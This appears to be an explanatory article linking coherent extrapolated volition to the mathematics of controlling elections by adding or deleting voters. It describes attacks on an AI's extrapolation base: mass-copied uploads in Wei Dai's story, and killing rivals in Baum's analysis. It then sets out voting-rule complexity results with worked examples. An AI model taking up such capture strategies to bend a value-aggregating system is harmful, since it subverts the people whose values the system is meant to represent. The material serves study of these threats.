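# Electoral control by adding or deleting voters, and the gaming of an AI's extrapolation base

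## What is an extrapolation base, and how could someone game it?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for what a very capable artificial intelligence should try to do, set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better. It would then act on the wishes they would largely share, rather than follow its owners' orders or a list of moral rules from its programmers. The people whose wishes it works out and combines form the extrapolation base. Because the AI takes its goals from the base, anyone who can add or remove people may be able to change what the AI does.

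Elections have the same weakness. Since 1992, computer scientists have studied how an attacker can change an election's result by adding or deleting voters, which they call control. Their results are directly relevant to CEV.

People already extrapolate their friends' wishes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account of the idea, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find lemonade but no orange juice, and you bring him the lemonade because you suppose he would ask for it if he could see what you see. A person may lack more than facts. Someone set on revenge might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a society over time. Someone who believes they campaign against green shoes out of kindness might stop after seeing how much of their motive was bitterness towards the people who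 wear them. CEV would make such corrections for everyone. Since nobody grows up alone, it would also model how people change one another's minds.

People extrapolated in this way would still disagree about a great deal. Nearly all of them would object to a machine that turned them into paperclips, but they would probably never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should therefore prevent the first and leave the second to them. Yudkowsky wanted the strength and clarity of wishes to count as well as their number, so a minor, muddled preference in 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one in 10%. He also wanted blocking an action to be easier than bringing one about. CEV therefore needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many individuals' preferences into one collective choice. The 2004 paper describes that rule in words but gives no formula.

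### Why all living humans

Yudkowsky's extrapolation base is every human alive at the time. The obvious alternative is a smaller group of the people who build or fund the AI. He rejected that partly because programmers have no special right to decide everyone's future, and partly because a narrow base gives everyone outside it a reason to fight over the project.

He tested the idea on an extreme case in which al-Qaeda's programmers were about to build the first such AI and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. An outsider could not persuade them to extrapolate only outsiders, and they could not persuade an outsider to extrapolate only Muslims. But each side could accept the other's advice to extrapolate everybody. On Arbital he calls this a Schelling point, a solution people converge on without bargaining because it stands out.

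Contributors do keep a veto in the later version. Yudkowsky worried that 90% of humanity might, even after honest extrapolation, favour a world in which they could own and hurt artificial people. In his three-stage procedure, the AI first works out the CEV of everyone, then the CEV of the contributors alone, weighted by what each contributed. The contributors' CEV can accept or reject the first result but not amend it. If it rejects the result, the AI repeats the extrapolation of all humans but discards any part of it that would ignore other people's welfare if it held unchecked power. If the contributors' CEV rejects this second result too, the system shuts down.

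Yudkowsky gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out of the extrapolation base. The first is that including them at the outset could make a mistake permanent. If humans would on reflection want animals to have a say, human volitions can arrange it, and if humans would not, the case for including animals looks weaker. The second is that extrapolated animals might want appalling things, such as a world where they rule over other suffering animals. He notices that a contributor could use either argument word for word to exclude the rest of humanity, so he relies on a third reason, which is that animals, unlike other people, do not sponsor the project, allow it to proceed or grow angry at being left out. People who care about animals can use their share of influence to protect them, and a small minority that cares strongly may be enough if most people are indifferent.

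Yudkowsky treats the other candidates in much the same way. All the sapient beings in the universe would include many with wishes as alien to us as a parasitic wasp's, and they are not here to object if we leave them out. The dead are a harder case, because their volitions would resemble ours and some of them helped us. His example is the physicist Leo Szilard, whom a supermajority of the living can decide to include if that seems right, and who cannot complain if they do not. Yudkowsky does include small children, uncontacted tribes and any cryonics patients whom medicine could revive, though they have no more power to object than Szilard has. He includes them because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, because their relatives might take offence if they were left out, and because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead.

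A critic replying on the same Arbital page doubted that this boundary stands out. One person will want equal weight for every living human, and another will want it for every creature the AI can extrapolate. A rich person may prefer weights that follow present influence, and a parent of many children may want future generations to count. Equal weight also takes influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs, so it could provoke the conflict it is meant to avoid.

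The critic has a point, and the case for living humans is also quite political, since it rests on who is around to object and how simple the line is to draw. Neither consideration picks out a fixed list of people. "Everyone alive" means whoever is alive when the AI takes its count, and people can act beforehand to change who that is.

### A trillion copies of Dr. Evil

The computer engineer Wei Dai turned this into a very short story, *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, which LessWrong lists under *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) with the date 3 June 2010. The year is 2045, and Dr. Evil has lost the race to build a superintelligent AI. The Singularity Institute's system is in its last tests and will run CEV in a week. Dr. Evil can scan a brain and run it as software, called an upload, but his uploads run far too slowly to help him catch up.

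Then he sees that he doesn't need to catch up. CEV gives every human equal weight, and an upload of a human is surely human, so a trillion uploads of himself would outweigh everyone else. He has room to store only a few hundred. A trillion identical files would compress to hardly more than the size of one, but the AI might count identical copies as a single person. So he gives each copy a slightly different experience before adding it to the archive. The copies now all differ but still share almost all their information, and the compressed trillion just fits. He then waits for the week to pass.

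If *n* people exist and an attacker adds *m* copies, the original people keep *n*/(*n* + *m*) of the total weight. With 8 billion people and a trillion copies, that is 8/1,008, or about 0.8%. Dr. Evil needs only a little over 8 billion copies for a majority. Without compression, he could have stored only a few hundred uploads, which would have given him less than a ten-millionth of the weight.

It is easy to question the story's assumptions that the system would accept a file in an archive as a living human and would treat two minds that differ by one brief memory as two people. Readers of the story also pointed out that extrapolation might make Dr. Evil a better man, in which case his trillion votes would go to something harmless. One of them added that a trillion megalomaniacs would each want to be in charge, so the copies would compete with one another as much as with humanity. That objection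 applies to a purely selfish attacker, but not to one who wants the world to be a certain way and does not mind who runs it, since all of his copies would want the same thing. The attacker also does not have to copy himself. Anyone able to make minds to order could choose ones whose wishes survive extrapolation. A manufactured voter is a new member of the base whose preferences the attacker chooses, whether by copying or by design.

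The base could also shift without an attacker. Another reader imagined a scientist who splits himself into trillions of branches, has each examine one hypothesis, and merges or discards them once the answer is found. If the AI did its count halfway through this process, the scientist would accidentally control the future.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses the general problem of mass-produced digital minds that have stronger claims to resources and influence than any human has. The problem also affects ordinary politics, and the forum post *Ideas wanted* invited suggestions on what should happen to "one person, one vote" once someone can copy a person many times.

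### Killing the other side

Soon after the story appeared, a commenter pointed out that Dr. Evil had the cruder option of killing everyone who disagreed with him. An AI that looked only at the living would then find broad agreement and no sign that anything was wrong.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute analysed this kind of attack in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024). His subject is wider than CEV and takes in any AI that draws its values from those of a whole society. Such a system depends on three choices. Standing settles who counts. Measurement settles how the system learns what each of them values, which in CEV means extrapolation. Aggregation settles how the system combines the results. An attacker can interfere with each choice while people are designing the system, or can leave the design alone and change the world to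 which it applies, which Baum calls manipulating the implementation. His examples are these:

| | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander, as politicians do when they draw districts to suit their party | None |

The last cell is empty because Baum counts any change to how a system combines values as a change to its design, even when an outsider makes the change by hacking. He uses "manipulation" for good influences, such as teaching ethics, as well as bad ones. Voting specialists usually keep the word for voters who misstate their own preferences.

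Dr. Evil's trick belongs in the same category as murder. The designers have written a fair rule, that everyone counts equally, and he exploits it without changing it, so honest programmers are no defence against him. Baum also mentions the copying attack. If AI systems had standing, someone could mass-produce them to dominate the choice, perhaps just by copying the software onto new hardware.

In his main example, one country spends its money on AI research while another spends its money on weapons. The first country builds the advanced AI and, on principle, designs it to extrapolate the values of all current humans, including the second country's citizens. The second country then kills everyone in the first. Only the attackers' values are left for the AI to extrapolate, so the country that lost the race gets the AI it wanted.

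For this to work, the AI must take its count after the massacre and must not step in to stop it. Both assumptions are doubtful for a superintelligence, though less so for a system still in testing, like the one in Wei Dai's story. Baum thinks that the general prohibition on murder would restrain most people, and that killing on the necessary scale would take a state, which would consider it only for an enormous prize. Control of a superintelligence might be such a prize. He also worries about attackers who miscalculate, and recalls that governments planned for nuclear war for decades before anyone discovered nuclear winter, which would have ruined the attacker as well.

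The example complicates Yudkowsky's argument that a broad base removes the motive to fight. A broad base does remove one motive, since no country has to win the race to have a say. But it also creates a motive to kill other people in the base, because each death raises the survivors' share. If the first country had extrapolated only its own citizens, its rival could not have captured the AI by killing them, but would have had every reason to attack before the AI was finished.

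Killing has already altered the base. Baum points to the genocide of Indigenous peoples, who would otherwise make up a much larger part of humanity, perhaps a large majority in the Americas. He finds that they tend to value nonhuman beings and future generations more than other populations do, so an AI that polled the living would give those concerns less weight than it would have without the genocide. Deaths from imported disease make the size of the effect hard to estimate. Governments have also shaped populations by influencing births. Baum cites forced sterilisation in many countries and Israeli fertility policy, which aimed partly to keep a Jewish majority.

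Baum describes manipulation as a challenge that earlier work had overlooked, which seems fair for the academic literature on AI ethics. But Wei Dai's readers had discussed some of the same issues fourteen years earlier, and researchers studying elections had examined the mathematics of adding and deleting voters even before that.

### Three voting rules

A voting rule is an aggregation rule that takes everyone's votes over a set of alternatives and returns a winner, or sometimes a tie or no winner. Three simple rules are enough to begin with.

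Under plurality voting, each voter names one alternative. The alternative that the most voters name wins.

Under approval voting, each voter marks every alternative that he or she finds acceptable. The alternative with the most marks wins.

In Condorcet voting, voters rank all the alternatives, and the winner is the one that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. Sometimes no alternative does, because majorities can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

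The choice of rule can matter as much as the votes. Take nine voters and three alternatives:

| Voters | Ranking, best first | Alternatives they approve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A |
| 3 | C, B, A | C |
| 2 | B, C, A | B and C |

Plurality elects A, with four votes to C's three and B's two. Approval voting elects C, with five approvals to A's four and B's two. B is the Condorcet winner, beating A five to four and C six to three.

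Now two newcomers join who rank C first, B second and A last. The plurality winner changes to C, with five votes to A's four, although none of the original nine voters changed their minds. B is still the Condorcet winner because it beats C by six to five. A third newcomer with the same ranking would tie B and C head to head, and a fourth would make C the Condorcet winner.

### Easy and hard problems

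Dr. Evil didn't have to choose whom to add, because every copy served him equally well. An attacker who has to add real people has a harder task, because their views are mixed and someone who helps C against A may hurt C against B. An attacker who can add only a few people must work out which ones, and the number of possible selections grows very quickly. Computer scientists have standard terms for how hard such a calculation is.

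An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. With a cube, doubling the input multiplies the work by eight. Computer scientists consider such growth tolerable and treat polynomial time as a rough definition of "fast". Finding the winner under any of the three rules above is fast in this sense. An exponential algorithm might take 2 to the power of the input size steps, so adding a single item doubles the work, and adding a few dozen makes the algorithm too slow to use. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm can answer.

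NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find the proof quickly. Suppose a teacher has a list of trios of pupils who are willing to work together. Can she choose trios from the list so that every pupil in the class is in exactly one? With six pupils, she can try every combination. With 60 pupils and 200 willing trios, she needs to choose 20 trios, and there are more than 10²⁷ ways to do so. A computer testing a billion selections a second would take about 50 billion years to try them all. But if a colleague gives her a solution, she can check it in a minute or two by ticking off the names.

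The teacher's problem is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that polynomial-time procedures can translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast algorithm for the trios would therefore give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems in scheduling, routing and circuit design, and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, in which case no such algorithm exists.

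A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in this way, even if the NP-hard problem is not itself in NP. NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P and NP differ, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, but many instances may still be easy. The teacher might have an easy list and find her 20 trios before the bell.

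## What does it mean to control an election by adding or deleting voters?

The study of control grew out of an older problem, that voters sometimes gain by lying about what they want. Under the Borda count with three alternatives, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Suppose five voters rank the alternatives A, B, C, another five rank them B, A, C, and one ranks them C, A, B. A wins with 16 points to B's 15 and C's 2. If two of the voters who prefer B falsely rank A last, A drops to 14 points and B wins. The example comes from *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2006), where all five of B's supporters lie, although two are enough.

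Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no reasonable voting rule avoids this problem. If a rule always picks exactly one winner from three or more alternatives, each alternative can win under some set of votes, and no single voter dictates the result, then in some election a voter does better by misstating his or her preferences. John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz later proved a similar theorem for rules that allow ties.

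Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, looked for a way round these theorems. A dishonest voter has to work out which lie will help, and if that calculation is hard enough, a rule that is open to lying in principle might be safe in practice. Under many common rules, including plurality and Borda, the calculation is easy. To make a favourite win, the voter ranks it first and then fills each lower place with any alternative that can go there without overtaking it. If any ranking works, this procedure finds one. But it can fail under a rule close to the ones that chess federations use, which scores candidates by how many opponents they beat and breaks ties by adding up the scores of those beaten opponents, because ranking a favourite first may also help its rivals. Finding the winner under this rule is easy, but deciding whether one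 voter can make a given candidate win is NP-complete, even if the voter knows all the other votes.

Three years later the same researchers asked the same question about the person who runs the election. Their paper *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, in the journal *Mathematical and Computer Modelling* (1992), introduced the chair, who leaves every vote as it is but can add or remove voters or candidates, or split either group into separate rounds. The paper covered plurality and Condorcet voting, and considered only a chair who wants a chosen candidate to win. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) added approval voting and the opposite goal of stopping a candidate from winning.

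Political parties both add and delete voters. Faliszewski and colleagues mention vans that carry a party's supporters to the polls and advertisements meant to discourage the other side's supporters from voting. Poll taxes and literacy tests removed voters on a much larger scale. Hemaspaandra and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a lecturer hands out course evaluations on a day when the dissatisfied students are absent.

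### The four problems

In the adding problems, the chair starts with a set *C* of candidates, one of whom, *c*, is the target. There is a list *V* of registered voters and a pool *W* of unregistered ones, and the chair knows how everyone on both lists would vote. The chair may register at most *k* voters from the pool. The deleting problems have no pool, and the chair may remove at most *k* voters from *V*. Hemaspaandra and colleagues pose each problem as a yes-or-no question:

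| | Constructive control | Destructive control |
|---|---|---|
| Adding voters | Can the chair register at most *k* voters from *W* so that *c* is the sole winner? | Can the chair register at most *k* voters from *W* so that *c* is not the sole winner? |
| Deleting voters | Can the chair remove at most *k* voters from *V* so that *c* is the sole winner? | Can the chair remove at most *k* voters from *V* so that *c* is not the sole winner? |

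A destructive chair therefore succeeds if *c* loses, if *c* ties with someone else, or if the election has no winner. Some later work uses a looser standard for winning, under which a constructive chair needs *c* only to share the win, and a destructive chair has to prevent *c* from winning even jointly. *Control in Computational Social Choice* (Chen, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2025) describes both standards.

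Suppose 100 people vote by plurality, and A gets 40 votes, B 35 and C 25. A chair who wants B to be the sole winner can register six more B voters, which gives B 41 votes, or remove six A voters, which leaves A with 34. Adding or removing only five would produce a tie either way. A tie is enough to deny A a sole win, so the chair needs only five voters to do that. If shared wins count, five voters are enough to make B a winner, but stopping A from being a winner takes six.

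Adding and deleting require the same number of voters here only because B has a single rival to overtake. To make C the sole winner, the chair could add 16 C voters, but would have to delete 16 of A's voters and 11 of B's, for a total of 27.

The make-up of the pool matters too. If it contains four B voters and fifty C voters, the chair cannot make B the sole winner by adding voters from it. But adding 15 of the C voters would tie C with A, so a chair who only wanted to prevent A from being the sole winner would succeed.

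The assumption that the chair knows every vote sounds strong. Hemaspaandra and colleagues defend it partly by pointing to university departments, where after long discussion most people know where everyone stands. They also argue that full knowledge is a special case of any model in which the chair's knowledge can vary, so a problem that is hard with full knowledge is also hard in the more general model. Easiness does not carry over, because a fast algorithm that needs every vote is no use to a chair who doesn't know them all.

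A second convention is that the input lists the ballots one by one, so a thousand identical ballots take up a thousand entries, and an algorithm can count as "fast" even if its number of steps grows with the number of voters. A much shorter input could describe Dr. Evil's army as a trillion copies of one ballot. An algorithm that reads the ballots individually would be very slow relative to the length of that input.

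### Control, manipulation and bribery

Researchers distinguish control from two other attacks, both of which change votes. In manipulation, a group of voters choose their own ballots to make *c* win, given everyone else's ballots. In bribery, an outsider picks up to *k* existing voters and changes their ballots. In the plurality example, a briber needs to change only three ballots to make B the sole winner. Each voter who moves from A to B closes the gap by two, so three moves leave A with 37 votes and B with 38.

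The difficulty of one attack is a poor guide to the difficulty of another. Under approval voting, manipulation is easy because the manipulators should all approve *c* and nobody else, but bribery is NP-complete because the briber has to choose whom to bribe. Faliszewski and colleagues also describe an artificial rule for which bribery is easy and manipulation is hard.

Chen and colleagues consider control morally much worse than manipulation, because voters are entitled to use their own ballots as they like. Control is also the more pressing danger for CEV. An AI that works out what people would want on reflection does not have to rely on what they say they want. To manipulate the result, a member of the base would have to change what he or she would want on reflection, which is much harder than lying. But accurate extrapolation would not stop someone from changing who is in the base.

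### Immune, vulnerable and resistant

A rule is immune to a type of control if that control can never succeed, whatever the votes and however large *k* is. For constructive control, this means the chair can never make a candidate the sole winner unless that candidate already was. Condorcet voting, for instance, is immune to constructive control by adding candidates. If *c* is not the Condorcet winner, some rival already beats or ties *c* head to head, and adding candidates does not change that result.

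A rule that is not immune is susceptible, which means that the control works in at least one election. A susceptible rule is vulnerable if a polynomial-time algorithm can determine, for any election, whether the control can succeed, and resistant if answering that question is NP-hard. When plurality, Condorcet or approval voting is vulnerable to adding or deleting voters, a polynomial-time algorithm can also find a smallest set of voters to add or delete.

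Resistance makes control hard to plan in some elections, but only immunity rules it out. Because NP-hardness describes only the worst case, many elections under a resistant rule may still be easy to control, and a chair with enough time can try every permitted set of voters. Condorcet voting, for example, is resistant to constructive control by adding voters. Yet in the nine-voter election described earlier, adding four voters who ranked C first and B second was enough to make C the Condorcet winner, and anyone could work that out by counting.

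Destructive control tends to be easier than constructive control. If a rule always produces at least one winner, A fails to be the sole winner exactly when some rival wins or ties. So if the chair had a fast way to test whether a given candidate can be made at least a joint winner, he could run the test on each of A's rivals, and a single success would show that A can be blocked. This matters for CEV because Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to block an action than to bring one about. An attacker who only wants the AI to leave something undone has a destructive goal, which the design already makes easier to achieve.

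### Adding is deleting in reverse

Hemaspaandra and colleagues found a simple link between the two ways of changing the electorate. Every rule is either susceptible to both constructive control by adding voters and destructive control by deleting them, or immune to both. They leave out the proof as too easy to need one, and it takes two lines:

- If adding a group *G* to *V* makes *c* the sole winner, start with *V* and *G* together, where *c* is the sole winner, and delete *G*. Now *c* is no longer the sole winner.
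- If deleting *G* from *V* stops *c* from being the sole winner, start with *V* without *G*, where *c* is not the sole winner, and add *G* back. Now *c* is.

In the plurality example, six extra voters turned B from a loser into the sole winner with 41 votes. Removing the same six from the resulting 106 voters would take the win away from B. Constructive control by deleting voters and destructive control by adding them are related in the same way.

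A designer therefore cannot find a rule that is immune to only one half of such a pair. If killing members of an extrapolation base could ever stop an outcome from being the sole winner, then in some other case adding members could make an outcome the sole winner.

No useful voting rule can be fully immune to control by adding or deleting voters. Suppose that under some rule, adding or deleting voters never stops a sole winner from being the sole winner, and that *c* is the sole winner for some electorate. If we add a second electorate, made up of any voters at all, *c* must still be the sole winner. If we then delete the first electorate, *c* must be the sole winner for the second one alone. So, for a given set of candidates, the rule either elects the same sole winner whatever the votes or never elects a sole winner.

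The link between constructive control by adding voters and destructive control by deleting voters concerns whether control is possible, not how hard it is to plan. Condorcet voting, for example, is resistant to the first but vulnerable to the second. The proof of the link reverses an attack that has already worked, so the voters involved are already known. A chair planning a new attack has to find the right voters, and choosing which to add from a pool is a different search from choosing which to delete from the whole electorate.

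### When two types of control are the same

Researchers now treat 44 types of control as standard, counting both goals, both standards for winning and the various ways of splitting an election into rounds. Two types coincide under a given rule if, for every input, the chair can succeed at both or at neither. Edith Hemaspaandra, Lane Hemaspaandra and Curtis Menton found seven pairs that coincide under every voting rule. All seven involve splitting up the candidates, so they don't make the problems of adding or deleting voters easier to solve.

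In *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026) proved the first results about control types that differ under every voting rule. They showed that a constructive type never coincides with a destructive one. For voter control, they can prove this with an election that has one candidate, one voter and a limit of zero, so the chair can't add or delete anyone. Exactly one goal is then met, the constructive one if the candidate wins and the destructive one if the candidate does not.

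They also showed that the sole-winner and shared-winner versions of adding or deleting voters are equivalent exactly when the voting rule never returns more than one winner. Plurality can return a tie, so its versions differ. In the plurality example, the chair can add five voters to make B a joint winner, but not the sole winner.

Their method can compare deleting voters with deleting candidates, but not with adding voters, because only the adding problem includes a pool of voters to draw from. Take any rule that makes a candidate the sole winner whenever a majority of voters rank that candidate first. If two voters prefer A to B, removing A from the ballot makes B win, but removing one of the voters does not. Suppose instead that two voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D and a third ranks them D, A, B, C. Removing the first two voters makes D win, but removing any two of D's rivals leaves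 one whom the majority still prefers to D. So neither attack can always achieve what the other can. In CEV, someone who could remove options from the AI's consideration would have a different power from someone who could remove people from the base.

### From an electorate to an extrapolation base

Most of the model applies easily to CEV. The chair is anyone who can change the base before the AI counts it, and *k* is the number of people the attacker can add or remove in time. Dr. Evil's *k*, for example, was a few hundred until he thought of compressing his files, which increased it.

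Deleting voters is a particularly good model of gaming the extrapolation base, since an attacker who kills people has to choose from those who exist. Adding voters fits less well because the election model draws them from a fixed list of people with fixed preferences. Someone who can manufacture voters isn't limited to such a list and can choose both their number and their preferences, so the task is closer to coalitional manipulation, the problem of choosing a whole group's votes to make *c* win.

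The votes are also different, because the AI predicts them. An attacker would have to know what people would want after extrapolation, which may differ greatly from their present opinions. CEV would also model how people change one another's minds. Adding a voter in the control problems leaves every existing vote unchanged, whereas one persuasive newcomer to CEV might change what many existing members would want on reflection. Killing someone would remove their influence on others as well as their own share of the total.

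Finally, an election usually has one winner, whereas CEV might settle many questions and leave others to people. Researchers have already studied control beyond single-winner elections. Chen and colleagues cover committee elections, in which a chair may want to get someone onto the committee or keep someone off it. They also cover judgment aggregation, where a panel decides several logically connected questions and the attacker adds, removes or replaces judges.

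They also study group identification, in which a group's members decide who belongs to it. Under one rule, the group starts with the people everyone accepts, then adds anyone a current member accepts until there is nobody left to add. In their example, Anna, Belle, Chris and David each accept themselves. Anna also accepts the other three, Belle accepts Chris and David, and David accepts Chris. Only Chris is accepted by everyone, and he accepts nobody else, so he is the whole group. If an attacker removes him, David becomes the whole group. If the attacker then adds Grace, whom everyone accepts but who accepts only herself, she replaces David. An extrapolation base could be open to the same attack if the living may decide whether to include animals or the dead, as Yudkowsky suggests, because changing the initial members may also change whom they let in.

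| Election model | Extrapolation base | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Anyone able to change the base before the AI takes its count | Close |
| Registered voters, *V* | The people already in the base | Close |
| Pool, *W* | The people or minds an attacker could add | **Loose:** the pool is not fixed, because an attacker may be able to make new members |
| Limit, *k* | The number of members an attacker can add or remove in time | Close |
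| Candidates, *C* | The things the AI could do | Close |
| Target, *c* | The action an attacker wants to bring about or prevent | Close |
| Votes | Extrapolated volitions | **Loose:** the AI predicts them, and they may change when the membership changes |
| Winner | What the AI does | **Loose:** there may be many outcomes, or none on questions where people disagree |

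## Which voting rules are easy to control, and which are hard?

Plurality voting is vulnerable to all four kinds of voter control. Condorcet and approval voting are vulnerable to destructive control but resistant to constructive control, whether voters are added or deleted, so it is easy to plan how to block an alternative but hard to plan how to make one win. Bartholdi and colleagues proved the constructive results for plurality and Condorcet voting, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved the rest.

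### One vote each

Under plurality, a chair who wants to make *c* win by adding voters should register *c*'s supporters from the pool, since nobody else there can help. To make *c* win by deleting voters, the chair removes supporters of each rival that has at least as many votes as *c* until that rival is one vote behind. In the earlier election with 40 votes for A, 35 for B and 25 for C, this gives the 27 deletions that C needed. Both methods are greedy algorithms, which take the most useful step at each point and never undo one. They work here because each voter adds to only one candidate's total.

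Blocking a winner by adding voters takes slightly more care, because the pool may not contain enough supporters of the nearest rival. The chair ranks the rivals by how many votes they trail the winner, closest first, and picks the first with enough supporters in the pool to catch up. With the earlier pool of four B voters and fifty C voters, the chair skips B and adds 15 C voters so that C ties with A. Hemaspaandra and colleagues call this a "smart greedy" algorithm. Their "dumb greedy" algorithm, for deleting voters, finds the nearest rival and removes the winner's supporters until the two tie.

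Parliamentary elections in which each person votes for one party are also easy to control by adding or deleting voters. *Coalition Tactics* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who wants a coalition of parties to reach some share of the vote, such as half, under proportional representation. The attacker may also want a favourite party to hold a certain part of the coalition's votes. Some voters may cost more to add or delete than others, and parties below an electoral threshold may get nothing. Even then, a polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether the attack fits the attacker's budget. To add voters, it sorts the pool into supporters of the favourite party, of the rest of the coalition and of the opposition, then finds the lowest cost for each way of dividing the additions among the three groups. Adding opposition voters can help the attacker, because votes for a party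 that won't pass the threshold still raise the number needed to pass it, which may push a stronger opponent below it.

A threshold can give a few voters a great deal of influence. In one of Barr and colleagues' examples, 75 people vote and the threshold is 15%. The favourite party has 20 votes, its ally 10, and two opposition parties 25 and 20. The ally misses the threshold, so their coalition has only 20 of the 65 votes that count, or 31%. Two more votes for the ally would give it 12 out of 77, just over the threshold, and the coalition's share would rise to 42%.

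If there is no threshold and the attacker cares only about the coalition's total, deleting coalition parties or adding opposition parties can never help. Barr and colleagues proved that every other version of adding or deleting parties they considered is computationally hard.

### Why blocking is easy

In the nine-voter election used earlier, B is the Condorcet winner but beats A by only one vote. One newcomer who ranks A above B ties that contest, so B is no longer the Condorcet winner. Making C the Condorcet winner took four newcomers.

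In the general method for blocking a Condorcet winner *c*, the chair first computes *c*'s surplus over each rival, which is the number of voters who prefer *c* to that rival minus the number who prefer the rival. He rules out any rival if too few voters in the pool prefer it to *c* to cancel the surplus. Among the remaining rivals, he picks the one over which *c* has the smallest surplus and adds that many voters from the pool who prefer that rival to *c*. The same method works for approval voting, except that the surplus is the difference in approvals and the added voters are those who approve of the rival but not *c*.

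Once the chair has chosen a rival to *c*, he can ignore the other alternatives. All the voters in the pool who help that rival against *c* help equally, so he only has to count them. With *m* alternatives, he counts at most *m* − 1 times.

*c* has to beat all its rivals in the same election, so a chair who wants *c* to win can't deal with them one at a time. A new voter who approves *c* and two of its rivals helps *c* against everyone else but doesn't narrow the gap with those two. So whether a new voter is useful depends on which others the chair adds.

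### The teacher's trios as an election

The proof that approval voting resists constructive control uses the teacher's problem from earlier, which computer scientists call exact cover by three-element sets. Hemaspaandra and colleagues turn any list of willing trios into an election that the chair can control if and only if the teacher can choose trios from the list so that every pupil is in exactly one.

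Suppose the class has 3*k* pupils. The candidates are the pupils and an outsider, *w*, whom the chair wants to be the sole winner. Each of the *k* − 2 registered voters approves every pupil but not *w*. The pool has one voter for each willing trio, who approves *w* and the three pupils in that trio. The chair may add at most *k* voters.

With *k* = 3, there are nine pupils, one registered voter and a limit of three additions. Before the chair acts, each pupil has one approval and *w* has none. Let the pool be:

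| Pool voter | Approves *w* and these pupils |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 |
| Q | 3, 4, 5 |
| R | 4, 5, 6 |
| S | 6, 7, 8 |
| T | 7, 8, 9 |

If the chair adds one voter, *w* has one approval and the pupils in that voter's trio have two. If he adds two, *w* has two approvals, but so does every pupil in either trio. He must therefore add three voters, which gives *w* three approvals. A pupil in one of the added trios then has two approvals, but a pupil in two of them has three and ties with *w*, so *w* wins alone only if no pupil appears twice. The three trios have nine places for nine pupils, so if no pupil appears twice, each appears exactly once.

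Adding P, R and T works because *w* gets three approvals and every pupil gets two. Adding P, Q and T fails because pupil 3, who is in both P and Q, ties with *w*, while pupil 6 is in none of the three.

The same reasoning holds for any *k* above 1. The outsider can get at most *k* approvals, and the pupils start at *k* − 2, so each can gain only one more if the outsider is to win. The teacher's class of 60 pupils with 200 willing trios becomes an election with 61 candidates, 18 registered voters, a pool of 200 and a limit of 20. A computer can write out that election in almost no time, so a fast algorithm for the chair's problem would also give one for the teacher's, and for every other problem in NP.

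For deleting voters, Hemaspaandra and colleagues start with all the candidates tied. Each willing trio becomes a voter who approves only those three pupils. Other voters approve *w*, along with whichever pupils need extra approvals to make the tie. The chair may delete *k* voters. To make *w* the sole winner, he must remove at least one approval from every pupil, and *k* trios can cover all 3*k* pupils only if they don't overlap.

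If each pool voter approved *w* and only two pupils, the teacher would be arranging pairs instead of trios, and fast algorithms for pairing have existed since the 1960s. *Weighted Electoral Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2013) reports a result by Lin with the same boundary. If every voter must approve exactly *t* candidates, constructive control by adding voters is easy when *t* is three or less and NP-complete when it is four or more. Control by deleting voters is already NP-complete when *t* is three, because the voters the chair removes don't need to approve *w*.

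### Other rules

Researchers have classified many more rules in this way. Zorn (2025), in *Computational Analysis of Electoral Control in Single- and Multiwinner Elections*, defines most of the following:

- **Borda**, described earlier for three alternatives, gives *m* − 1 points for a first place among *m* and one point fewer for each place below.
- **Copeland** gives an alternative one point for each rival it beats head to head and a fixed fraction of a point for each tie.
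- **Maximin** scores an alternative by its worst head-to-head contest, counting the voters who take its side there.
- **Bucklin** counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on until some alternative has the support of more than half the voters. The one with the most support at that stage wins.
- **Fallback** works like Bucklin, but voters rank only the alternatives they approve. If none ever reaches a majority, the one with the most approvals wins.
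- **Range voting** lets each voter give every alternative a mark between zero and a fixed maximum. The highest total wins.

In the nine-voter election, Borda, Copeland, maximin and Bucklin all elect B. Fallback elects C, because the two voters who approve both B and C bring C up to five supporters.

| Rule | Making an alternative win | Blocking an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
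| Approval | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Range | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Fallback | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Bucklin | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Borda | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Condorcet | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Copeland | Resistant | Resistant |
| Maximin | Resistant | Resistant |

Several rules are hard to control because approval voting is hard to control. An approval ballot is a range ballot that uses only the lowest and highest marks, so a chair who could quickly control every range election could control every approval election too. If enough voters in a fallback election approve nobody, no alternative can reach a majority, and fallback becomes approval voting.

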